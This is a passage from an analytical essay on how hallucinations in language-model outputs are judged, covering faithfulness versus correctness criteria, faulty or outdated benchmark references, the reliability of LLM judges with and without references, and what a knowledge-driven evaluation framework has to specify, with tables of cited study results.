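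The human labels are less certain for additions than for core answers. One answer that both annotators passed describes an ancient method of painting statues called "flesh-toning", which does not appear to be an established term. If the annotators missed some false additions, a few of the judges' "false positives" were real hallucinations. This is hard to assess because the group didn't record how often the annotators looked beyond the reference.

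Long answers were also harder to judge in general. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. They disagreed on 20–23% of a further 258 answers that were cut off by a length limit.

The exact error rates probably don't carry over to other settings. One person supplied the main labels, the models that wrote the answers were small, and the questions were all in English and had short reference answers. A larger model might add more true details or fewer false ones. The direction of the errors is more likely to hold, since it follows from the rules and appeared with all seven judges.

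### When unsupported additions should count

The Helsinki group does not object to reference faithfulness in general. GPT-5.4 was wrong to flag the 381 sound answers only if the aim is to find false statements. No one labelled the 900 answers by the faithfulness rule, so the study can't show how well GPT-5.4 did the task in the support prompt.

For some tasks, it is right to count true additions as hallucinations. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses from six models that had to work from supplied material. The models answered questions using web passages, described restaurants and bars using business records, and summarized news. Annotators marked unsupported additions as hallucinations even if they might be true, such as a baseless claim that a restaurant took credit cards.

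Niu and colleagues give two reasons. First, models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their knowledge goes out of date. A restaurant that took cards when the model was trained, for example, may not take them now. Second, developers of such systems usually tell the models not to state facts without support. The record is supposed to protect the user from guesses, so an addition it doesn't support counts as a hallucination even when it is true.

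They also attached an extra tag to additions that may be true, so that evaluators who care only about falsehoods can exclude them. Another tag covers claims based on empty fields. For example, some models write that there is no outdoor seating when the record has no entry for it. The annotators counted this as a hallucination because a missing entry doesn't mean the answer is no. A judge makes the same mistake when it treats a missing date as a contradicted one.

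Support also matters to readers who want to check an answer. Aaron Tay, who writes about academic search tools, gives the example of a system that retrieves a passage on the Eiffel Tower's height and completion date and answers that the tower is in Paris. The answer is true, but the passage doesn't mention Paris. In *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?* (2025), Tay argues that academics prefer answers that are faithful to their sources, even when a source is wrong, because they can follow the citation and judge for themselves. A citation that doesn't support its sentence wastes the reader's time, even if the sentence is true, and may end up in someone's paper.

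But strict faithfulness leaves open how much inference is allowed. Tay gave Google's NotebookLM a source stating that Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from January 1, 1959, and asked whether he was born after January 2 of that year. The tool failed to conclude that he was not. The source never mentions a birth date, so the answer depends on the background knowledge that people are born before they take office. The notation R ⊨ c doesn't specify what background knowledge is allowed, so two evaluators can both require support from the reference and still disagree because one allows common sense and the other does not. They are likely to disagree more in a specialist field, where an expert will find many things obvious that a lay annotator would mark as unsupported.

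### How often are additions true?

Faithfulness can also serve as an easier-to-check substitute for correctness if most unsupported statements are false. That used to be a reasonable assumption. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people use Wikipedia and Google to check 1,869 one-sentence summaries that contained hallucinations. They accepted that hallucinations are not always errors, but even for BERTS2S, the model that most often produced unfaithful but true summaries, over 90% of the hallucinations were wrong.

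That assumption fails in the Helsinki study. GPT-5.4 flagged 778 answers when given the support prompt, and 381 of them (49%) were sound. The studies differ in task and in what they count, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they do show that whether the substitution works depends on how often a model's additions are true. That rate has probably risen as models have learned more facts, and it should be higher for popular trivia than for the details of yesterday's news.

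In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) gave true additions their own category. They looked at named entities in summaries, such as people and places, and called an entity a factual hallucination if a reader couldn't infer it from the source but it was correct according to world knowledge. This category lets an evaluator report unsupported and false statements separately.

Counting true additions as hallucinations can change which model looks better. *FaithBench* (2024), by Bao, Li and colleagues, had annotators label hallucinations in summaries from ten models. They labelled a hallucination "benign" if common sense or world knowledge supported it and a reader might welcome it, "unwanted" if it was not benign, and "questionable" if people might reasonably differ. The table shows the share of summaries with at least one hallucination of the kinds counted.

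| | Unwanted only | Unwanted, questionable and benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 84% |
| Phi-3-mini | 64% | 79% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations were counted, but joint seventh when benign ones were included. Phi-3-mini, a much smaller Microsoft model, did worse than Sonnet on the first count and better on the second. The rates are based on only about 60 summaries per model, and they are far above normal because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. On this evidence, a company that wants summaries with nothing added might still prefer Phi-3-mini, but it would be the wrong choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid false or contradicted statements.

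### Stating the criterion

A benchmark can avoid much of this confusion by saying what it measures. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M³*, do so for a dataset of answers and dialogue summaries in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. They write P(y) for the set of basic statements in an output y, and P(y\*) for the statements in the reference. An output is consistent with the reference if

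P(y) ⊆ P(y\*),

which means that every statement in the output is also in the reference. Anything else is a hallucination, explicitly "relative to the reference".

This is the faithfulness rule in another notation, so it also penalises true additions. That probably matters little in Abdaljalil and colleagues' own dataset. They had a language model insert one entity error, relation error or unsupported statement into each reference text instead of collecting ordinary model answers, and few of the insertions are likely to be true by accident. The same definition would penalise far more true additions if someone applied it to answers that models write freely.

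Two native speakers per language checked the edited texts, and their average kappa ranged from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English. Agreement was about as high in the Helsinki study, which used a different criterion. People can agree well on whether a text goes beyond its reference, but this doesn't show that the additions are false.

Other labelling rules mix the two criteria. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations by comparing several models, rejects ROUGE-L labels as too noisy and uses a judge model instead. The judge sees a list of acceptable answers and sometimes a list of known wrong ones. It must flag any answer that contradicts the acceptable answers, matches a wrong one, or introduces "fabricated factual content not supported by the provided truth specification". "Fabricated" suggests that the content has to be false, while "not supported" suggests that it only has to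 be missing from the specification. A judge could reasonably label answer (b) either way, and two strong models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, have already read a similar instruction very differently.

### Judges that let true additions through

When the aim is faithfulness, a judge's knowledge can interfere with its assessment. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 1,336 news summaries. About a third are faithful to the article. Another third contain an added description that is true but not in the article, such as "a city of the United Kingdom" after "Belfast", and the rest contain a false one, such as "a city in America". The judge has to sort the summaries into these three groups.

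Using the article and its own knowledge, GPT-4o achieved an F1 score of 0.46 on the three labels, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of its errors from a run in which it reasoned step by step. In 19 of them, GPT-4o labelled an addition faithful, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed that the article contained the information. In nine others, it labelled an addition false for lack of evidence.

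Larger models did not solve the problem. In the Qwen2.5 family, scores rose with size up to 32 billion parameters, but the 72-billion version did no better. Retrieving evidence from the article and, separately, from a store of background knowledge raised GPT-4o's score only to 0.50. These models are now old, and the additions were all short phrases inserted after a name, which are easier to overlook than a new sentence.

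Recent judges still differ in how strictly they apply a faithfulness criterion. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) treats factual contradictions and conflicts with a supplied source as separate tasks, each with its own definition. The source task uses 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, whose human labels count true additions as hallucinations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinations but flagged 28.8% of the sound responses. A much cheaper model called pplx, which returns a label and a probability instead of text, missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and flagged 3.2% of the sound responses.

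Both models were right 82.7% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of response. An evaluator who looked only at that average would think the models were interchangeable, but GPT-6 Sol would report a much higher hallucination rate than the other model for the same responses.

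## What if the reference is wrong, and would judging without one be better?

Suppose the makers of a benchmark had trusted the 1818 review and stored "Percy Shelley" as the author of *Frankenstein*. A judge that follows the reference would accept "Percy Shelley" and call "Mary Shelley" a hallucination. Switching from the support criterion to the correctness criterion wouldn't help, because a claim that contradicts the reference is a hallucination under both.

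Few references are as wrong as that one, but some are wrong from the start, some go out of date, and some give only one of several valid answers.

### How many references are wrong?

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, went through more checks than most. OpenAI included a question only if two people independently gave the same answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), a third person then answered 1,000 of the questions and disagreed with the stored answer on 5.6% of them. Staff traced half of these disagreements to mistakes by the third person or in the grading, and the other half to real problems, such as ambiguous wording or contradictory websites. OpenAI therefore estimates the dataset's error rate at about 3%.

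Other audits give similar figures. For *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), a researcher looked up 100 TriviaQA references online and found three wrong and five incomplete. Experts corrected 3.2% of the questions in *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on the Islamic scholarly tradition. That figure is probably a minimum, because the corrections came from 462 questions that automatic checks had flagged.

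A 3% error rate in the references matters little when testing a weak model but a lot when testing a strong one. If a model answers 40 questions in 100 correctly, faulty references cause about one of those answers to be marked as a hallucination, alongside 60 real errors. If it answers 95 correctly, about three are wrongly marked, alongside five real errors, so more than a third of its supposed hallucinations are correct answers. The TriviaQA audit shows the same concentration. Half of its sample consisted of 25 questions that the tested model had supposedly got wrong, and all three faulty references were among them.

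### What corrections do to scores

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They first removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, then dealt with faulty references. The table shows how each later step changed the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

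| Step | Questions left | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before corrections | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove non-numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Remove numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add an acceptable range to numeric references | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The corrections raised the score by 4.4 points, and removing easy questions then lowered it by 2.8. The final score is close to the model's 55.1 on the original SimpleQA, so comparing the two published scores would hide most of the effect of the corrections.

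The ranges fixed a problem with the grading rule, which had required numbers to match to the last significant figure. The reference for visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was 2,111,578, and the old rule rejected an answer of 2,111,532. The new range, 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, accepts that answer but would also accept a fairly rough guess.

The two steps for conflicting sources removed 145 of the 1,218 questions, or 12%, which is four times OpenAI's estimate. The figures may still be compatible, because when Haas and colleagues thinned out the original set, they preferred to keep questions that three older models had all answered incorrectly. Questions with wrong references are likely to be among them.

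The same preference complicates comparisons between models. Compared with the old set, scores on the new one range from 4.4 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.9 points higher for OpenAI's o4-mini. Three models had statistically significant falls. One was GPT-4o, which had helped select the hard questions, and the other two were close relatives of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had also helped select them. The selection probably explains more of those falls than the corrected references do.

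Wrong references can also make a model look overconfident, because a confident correct answer that the benchmark rejects looks like a confident hallucination. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), one reference credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was correct. Fixing this and accepting variants such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell" raised accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the very difficult test Humanity's Last Exam, had a larger effect. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions and from 45 to 36 on the full set.

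Auditors often start with the questions on which a good model disagrees with the reference. This is efficient, but it misses references that are wrong in the same way as the model, so the corrections tend to raise scores. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a test on long documents, took its corrections only from questions that one system answered confidently but got no credit for, so the error rate of the whole set is still unknown.

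References written by experts still need auditing, particularly for claims that take long research to check. In a controlled study in the University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, unassisted experts were right about only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. The researchers recommend checking both the model's answer and the benchmark when they disagree.

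### Outdated and incomplete references

The correct answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?" changed from China to India in 2023, but the benchmark SelfAware still lists China. A medical reference can also go out of date when a new edition of a guideline appears.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (*When Benchmarks Age*, 2025) picked out the time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks and searched the web in July 2025 for current answers. They counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the reference was out of date. The percentages below are shares of the time-sensitive questions, not of whole benchmarks.

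| Benchmark | Released | References that differ from the current answer | Current answers marked wrong, across eight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 11–22% |

Some of these figures look too high. BoolQ contains only yes-or-no questions, and it is hard to believe that nearly two thirds of the time-sensitive answers reversed in six years. Annotators found that about 90% of the retrieved answers they checked reflected the evidence, so errors in the search account for some of the difference. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini has the highest figure for current answers marked wrong, at 24%. If that figure were right, the model would have known the current answer to almost every question with an outdated reference. More likely,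 its answers tended to match the "current" ones because Jiang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to extract those from the search results.

Incomplete references mostly lead evaluators to reject correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), when 624 answers were judged against references alone, 5 were wrongly accepted and 66 wrongly rejected, mostly because the references left out valid answers. The researchers also tested judges on 26 answers that an older dataset had marked incorrect but their own annotators considered correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges with retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. An evaluator can therefore usually trust a match with the reference, but should look for other evidence before calling a mismatch a hallucination.

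It is hard to list every valid answer without also including answers to a different question, which a judge could then accept. AmbigQA is a dataset of ambiguous questions, each with several rewritten versions and their answers. For "Who has the highest number of likes on Instagram?", it offers separate versions for 2015, 2016 and 2017. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) excludes this question from a cleaned-up version of the dataset because the original has only one answer, and adding a year changes the question.

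### When the judge disagrees with the reference

So far, the judge has followed the reference. But a judge model has also learned many facts in training, and these can conflict with the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such conflicts by replacing correct references with wrong ones.

The questions came from four datasets: NQ-Open, PopQA (questions about people, places and works), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). In a random swap, the new reference came from another question with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer. For a question whose original reference was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the random swap used Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football, and the plausible swap used Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

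Each question had two sentence-length answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the new reference. The judge had to accept the answer that matched the reference it was given and reject the other, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of six of the 13 judges before and after the swap.

| Judge | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | FreshQA, random swap |
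| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% | 96.5% → 70.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% → 35.1% | 84.7% → 69.1% | 93.4% → 77.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% | 97.1% → 64.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% | 98.1% → 69.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 93.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% | 97.6% → 95.1% |

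The most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the new reference. When the new reference was the answer the judge would have given, the gap almost disappeared, so the judges could do the task. The gap was also larger for well-known people and for facts that never change, where a model's memory is likely to be strongest.

The "knowledge-driven failures" in the paper's subtitle are therefore failures that come from the judge's memory. The phrase does not refer to knowledge-driven frameworks, which check claims against an explicit body of knowledge such as a set of documents.

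Changing the prompt helped only partly. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o lost 48.7 points under the standard prompt and 34.1 with a firmer instruction. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points but reduced the loss for plausible swaps on all four datasets.

Lee and colleagues conclude that even strong judges are vulnerable and that larger models are no safer. This is fair for the older models, but GPT-5 lost less than three points in every test, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the non-reasoning version. Newer judges may well be closer to GPT-5. Random swaps produce absurd references that a real benchmark would rarely contain, so the smaller losses from plausible swaps are a better guide to ordinary use.

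Overriding the reference can give the label a reader would want, as when a judge accepts "India" despite SelfAware's outdated reference. But the evaluator then no longer knows which standard produced the score, because the judge follows the reference on some questions and what it learned in training on others. Overriding also causes an error if the evaluator has updated the reference but the judge learned the old fact.

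Judges follow a wrong reference much more readily when they don't remember a different answer. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) covers tool calls, where a model must pass the right values to another program. The researchers changed only the correct value in the reference text, replacing it with a wrong one. On two benchmarks, this lowered four judges' acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 percentage points and raised their acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58 points. A judge can't remember a value that exists only in one task's records, which probably explains the difference from trivia and science.

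### Judging without a reference

One obvious remedy is to drop the reference and ask the judge whether the answer is correct. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) proposes a simple model of why this is difficult. Without a reference, the judge has to solve the question itself and compare the result with the answer under review. Let *c* be the probability that the judge solves the question correctly and *k* the number of possible answers. If the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, then

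P(accept a correct answer) = c

P(accept a wrong answer) = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a judge that would answer correctly 70% of the time accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A judge that would answer correctly 25% of the time accepts 25% of both correct and wrong answers, so its verdict provides no information about whether an answer is correct.

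For free text, *k* is huge, and the model predicts that a judge without the necessary knowledge would reject almost everything. But in practice many judges are too generous, presumably because they accept answers that sound plausible or make the same mistakes as the language model they are judging.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges in three languages gave too much credit to wrong answers when they had no reference. They first tested how much the judges knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference and where it appeared. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though the usual effect may be much smaller. The changes generally agreed with a sample of human labels. Kranti and Vajjala recommend comparing a judge's verdicts with and without references on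 a sample before relying on it without them.

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested current judges on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. They calculated the reference answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Six systems, all built on the same small model, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Each judge saw the answers with the reference, with the material the system had retrieved, or with neither.

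| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kappa, with the reference | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Kappa, with retrieved material | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Kappa, with neither | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Wrong answers accepted, with the reference | 0.1% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Wrong answers accepted, with retrieved material | 8.9% | 30.1% | 25.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, with neither | 11.1% | 45.7% | 58.0% |

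With neither a reference answer nor other evidence to check against, both Qwen judges ranked first the system that answered from memory, which was right only 4.2% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30.7% of correct answers but was still slightly too lenient overall, marking 23.0% of answers correct when only 20.4% were. It was most lenient towards the system that could query the database, accepting 46.6% of its wrong answers, perhaps because figures from a database look authoritative. Showing it the queries and their results reduced that share to 26.0%.

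With retrieved material, Opus judged 20.8% of answers correct, close to the true 20.4% only because its errors nearly cancelled out. It rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted about as many wrong ones.

These questions are especially hard to judge without a reference because many ask for a median or a trend across a large number of papers, which no judge is likely to remember and eight retrieved passages can't establish. Removing the reference can reduce agreement much less elsewhere. A judge trained for six languages, covered in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), had a kappa of 0.69 to 0.75 with references and 0.63 to 0.68 without.

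A reference also helps less, or even does harm, when it is only one of many acceptable outputs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checking answers to questions had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sound answers and its accuracy on hallucinated ones) of 0.92 with the reference, 0.85 with relevant background knowledge and 0.65 with neither. When the judge checked summaries, a reference summary led it to wrongly flag more correct sentences, though under one of two scoring methods the increase could have been due to chance. The pattern is clearer in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), where a small judge, Kev-4B, was right 88% of the time with a reference on questions that mostly had one correct answer. On tasks with precise instructions to follow, it was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

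For short factual questions, a reference set with errors in 3% of its answers is still usually a better standard than a judge's memory. Dropping the reference makes more sense for open-ended tasks, but the judge needs some other standard.

### Can several judges correct one another?

A majority vote among judges can't reliably replace the reference, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three judges re-marked 92 medical benchmark cases that a fourth judge had got wrong. They repeated its mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Across several datasets, the median of the three never beat the best single judge and was up to 12.8 points worse. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because the researchers used the same data to choose that judge.

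Voting works particularly poorly when most judges are too lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes tests in which judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones, and a majority vote barely helped. The researchers suggest a "minority veto" instead, which lets a few dissenting judges reject an output. This should catch more hallucinations but also reject more correct outputs.

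Judges can also agree closely because of features that have little to do with accuracy. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT judges each scored a pitch for a Chinese tutoring company above 9 and praised its formatting. None mentioned that a 2021 policy had made the business model illegal. Agreement fell by 21–34% when the judges first had to set out relevant knowledge and write their own marking criteria.

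Song and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the earlier agreement was shallow. But judges using different criteria would agree less anyway, and sharing only the names of the criteria restored 62% of the total agreement. The tutoring example is more convincing because the judges agreed on a good score while missing a serious fault.

Surface features affect a judge's verdicts more in some languages than others. In *BabelJudge* (2026), padding an answer with redundant text misled the judge in 7.5% of English cases and 25% of Hindi ones. In Swahili, swapping the order of two answers left the judge's verdict unchanged only 48% of the time.

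### Rubrics for individual questions

A question-specific rubric describes what makes an answer acceptable or unacceptable, so it can allow for several valid answers. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) uses such rubrics for models that answer questions about audio. Many of its 12,000 questions contain a false premise, such as asking which violin technique a player uses in a recording of a solo piano. A model could answer well by correcting the mistake or by saying that it can't identify a violin technique.

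A language model drafted each rubric from the question and a description of the recording, in the form "Hallucinated if ... Grounded if ...". Seven graduate researchers labelled 1,000 responses by checking them claim by claim. Soi and colleagues then ran the judge on the labelled responses and looked for disagreements with the human labels. They revised the instructions for writing rubrics, regenerated the rubrics and repeated the comparison. For example, if a rubric for the violin question accepted only an explicit correction, but a human labelled "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip" as grounded, that would be a reason to broaden the rubric.

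People also labelled 1,000 responses from each of two older audio benchmarks. The original scoring methods gave much higher hallucination rates than the human labels, partly because the methods penalised answers that admitted uncertainty or corrected a false premise. The new judge's rates were close to the human ones.

That is encouraging, but rates can match even when individual judgements are wrong, because the errors can cancel out. On their own benchmark, Soi and colleagues measured agreement on the same labelled responses they had used to revise the rubrics and prompts. The prompt's six examples also came from those responses, so agreement on new ones could be lower.

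The rubrics also inherit any gaps in the descriptions behind them. The people who uploaded the recordings wrote some of these descriptions and may not have listed every sound. If a dog barks in the background and the description doesn't mention it, a model that correctly reports the bark may get a hallucination label.

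## What must a knowledge-driven framework specify?

"Knowledge-driven" describes any evaluation that splits an output into claims and checks each one against an explicit body of knowledge. The term is not a settled standard, and two such evaluations can label the same answer differently if they make different assumptions about how complete that knowledge is. Suppose a model reports a dog barking in a recording, and the bark is audible but missing from the written description. An evaluator who treats the description as a full account of the recording will mark the claim as false, while one who treats it as a few notes from the uploader can only mark it as unverified.

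### Claims, worlds and policies

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every test of hallucination depends on such assumptions, which are usually unstated. Their definition gives each assumption a symbol, so that evaluators have to specify it.

It starts with a reference world, W = (S, H, R). S is the set of states the world could be in, H is the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue or logs), and R is a set of rules for which states and histories can occur together. W can be a document, a database, a web page or a chess program, as long as someone can check claims against it. For an input x and an output y, the evaluator also needs

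- C(y), the claims in the output
- V(W, x), the view, which is the part of the world that the model can see
- P, the conflict policy, which settles disagreements between sources
- T(x, c), the truth function, which uses W and P to label each claim c true, false or unknown.

The output contains a hallucination, relative to W and P, if

T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

The simplest case is a stored reference answer, where the world never changes and the truth function looks the answer up in a list. A list may not be enough if the world changes. In a game, for example, a player may be able to see an object only after picking up a lamp.

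The view V affects what an error means, but not whether a claim is true. If a model with no documents names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the claim is false because the prize went to Jon Fosse. The model has misremembered or guessed. If it had been given the announcement, the same error would be a misreading. Adding a search tool changes V but not W, so it can lower a model's hallucination rate without teaching the model anything new.

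Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that come from mistaken beliefs about the world. They would exclude cases where a model is uncertain but sounds confident because its training rewarded it for doing so. Their formula can't make this distinction because it takes only the claims in the output as input, and a confident guess can produce the same false claim as a mistaken belief. This is a problem for explaining errors, but not for counting them.

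### Sherlock Holmes under two policies

Suppose a model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and the question "Where does Sherlock Holmes live?" It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues expect a summarization researcher to call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, and a researcher who works on general questions to accept it.

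The two researchers have the same passage, the same reply and the same facts about Holmes. They differ only in the conflict policy.

| Claim | Only the passage counts | Real-world facts override the passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holmes is a fictional character | unknown | true |
| Holmes has no real address | false | true |
| Label for the reply | hallucination | sound |

The reply "221B Baker Street" is correct under a policy that checks answers against the stories, but wrong under one that checks them against the real world, at least if the evaluator reads it as a claim about a real resident of London. Neither policy is better in general, since a reading test needs the first and someone who plans to write to Holmes needs the second. An evaluator who doesn't state a policy leaves the choice to the judge model.

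### Seven things to write down

For other people to interpret and repeat the scores, an evaluator has to specify seven things.

A knowledge-driven framework must first specify whether it measures faithfulness to the reference or factual correctness, because this determines how it scores true statements that the reference doesn't contain. If the evaluator leaves the criterion vague, the scoring of those statements depends on how the judge model interprets the prompt.

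The body of knowledge needs a name, a date and a version. Without a date, an evaluator can't tell whether "China" is a wrong answer to which country has the most people, or an answer that was right before 2023. Liu and colleagues recommend a source that is "bounded, task-specific, and versioned", such as a Wikipedia snapshot or a set of clinical guidelines. Their own example of a model that answers from retrieved documents doesn't meet this standard. It defines the world as the whole document collection plus "general world knowledge", which no one can date or give to a second evaluator.

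Any large body of knowledge will contain disagreements, so the evaluator needs a rule for resolving them. Suppose the body of knowledge includes both the 1818 review that credits *Frankenstein* to Percy Shelley and a modern library catalogue that credits Mary. Two rules seem sensible here, but preferring the latest source makes the answer "Percy Shelley" false, while preferring the source closest to the event makes it true. Without a rule, the label depends on which document the verifier (the component that decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim) finds.

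The verifier also needs a separate verdict for claims that the authority does not address. If it can choose only between true and false, it must either mark these claims false, as if the authority contradicted them, or accept them as true. The verifier should record this verdict even if an evaluator later merges it with another, because the evaluator can't separate claims that already share a label.

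A framework that splits the output into claims should keep their hedges. "The rash could be psoriasis" is a reasonable thing to tell a patient, but removing the hedge may make it false. Liu and colleagues insist on this distinction and exclude "X is likely true" from their definition of hallucination, unless the model gives a testable estimate such as "70% likely". One case can't show that a 70% estimate was wrong, so the framework needs many such estimates and has to score them separately from other claims. It should also report how many claims it excluded, because a model could otherwise avoid every hallucination label by adding "possibly" to each sentence.

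For each verdict, the framework should record the exact passage or database entry used as evidence. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the label came from the authority or from the judge's memory. A verifier that must cite a sentence is also less likely to rely on memory, as GPT-4o sometimes did with the news summaries.

Finally, an evaluator has to know how much of the subject the authority covers. Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims and finds 60 supported, 10 contradicted and 30 not addressed. The hallucination rate is 10% if the unaddressed claims count as sound, 40% if they count as hallucinated, and 14% if they are left out. An authority that covered less of the subject would contradict fewer claims, so the same model would look better under the first rule. The evaluator can prevent this by reporting the 30 unaddressed claims alongside the 10 contradicted ones.

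### Closed and open worlds

A knowledge-driven framework must specify what an evaluator should conclude when the authority has no record of something. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the records do not contain or imply is false, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown.

| | Supported by the records | Contradicted | Not addressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed world | true | false | false |
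| Open world | true | false | unknown |

A railway timetable is a closed world for most purposes, so if it lists no train at 9:15, there isn't one. An encyclopedia article about a novelist is an open world, because she may well have had a sister the article doesn't mention.

Few evaluators apply either assumption to everything. The stored answer "Mary Shelley" does not strictly contradict the answer "Percy Shelley", since a book can have two authors. To call the second answer false, an evaluator has to assume that the reference names every author. Most people would assume this without noticing, but if the reference gave no publication date, they would not conclude that the novel had none. In the Nobel example, Liu and colleagues likewise include a rule that the official records determine the winners for each year, which closes the list of winners but leaves everything else about Murakami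 open.

This choice also determines whether their definition unifies the older ones. Researchers who work on summaries have long counted unsupported additions as hallucinations, but the formula counts only false claims, not unknown ones. It can match the older usage only by assuming a closed world, in which anything the source does not support is false. In one example, an article reports that a company's revenue missed expectations and that its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply chains. The model's summary says she praised the company's strong performance. Liu and colleagues label this false because it conflicts with her explanation of the shortfall, but executives often explain a bad quarter and praise the company in the same call. The label holds only because a rule in the example makes the article a complete description of events. In an open world, the praise would be unknown and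 the formula would not count it as a hallucination.

The labels are less consistent for Freedonia, an invented country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. A retrieved document says that the country is fictional and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, that it is on the east coast, and that the population is two million. The first two claims are labelled false and the third unknown, because Freedonia might have a population within the film. By that reasoning, it might also have a capital within the film. An evaluator has to decide whether the claims are about the film or about real countries, and apply that decision to all three.

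If a framework assumes a closed world when its records are incomplete, it produces false positives, because it counts true details missing from the records as false. Assuming an open world when the records are complete leads to false negatives, since the framework labels invented details unknown instead of false. For most real subjects, it is safer to keep the world open, close only the lists that someone has checked for completeness, and report unknown claims separately.

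### What benchmark designers ask for

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, approach the problem from the other end. They ask what makes a good set of test cases for hallucination detectors, and list seven properties:

- hallucinations that models produced naturally, not on request
- test labels checked by people
- long source texts
- training labels with realistic mistakes
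- both contradictions and unsupported additions
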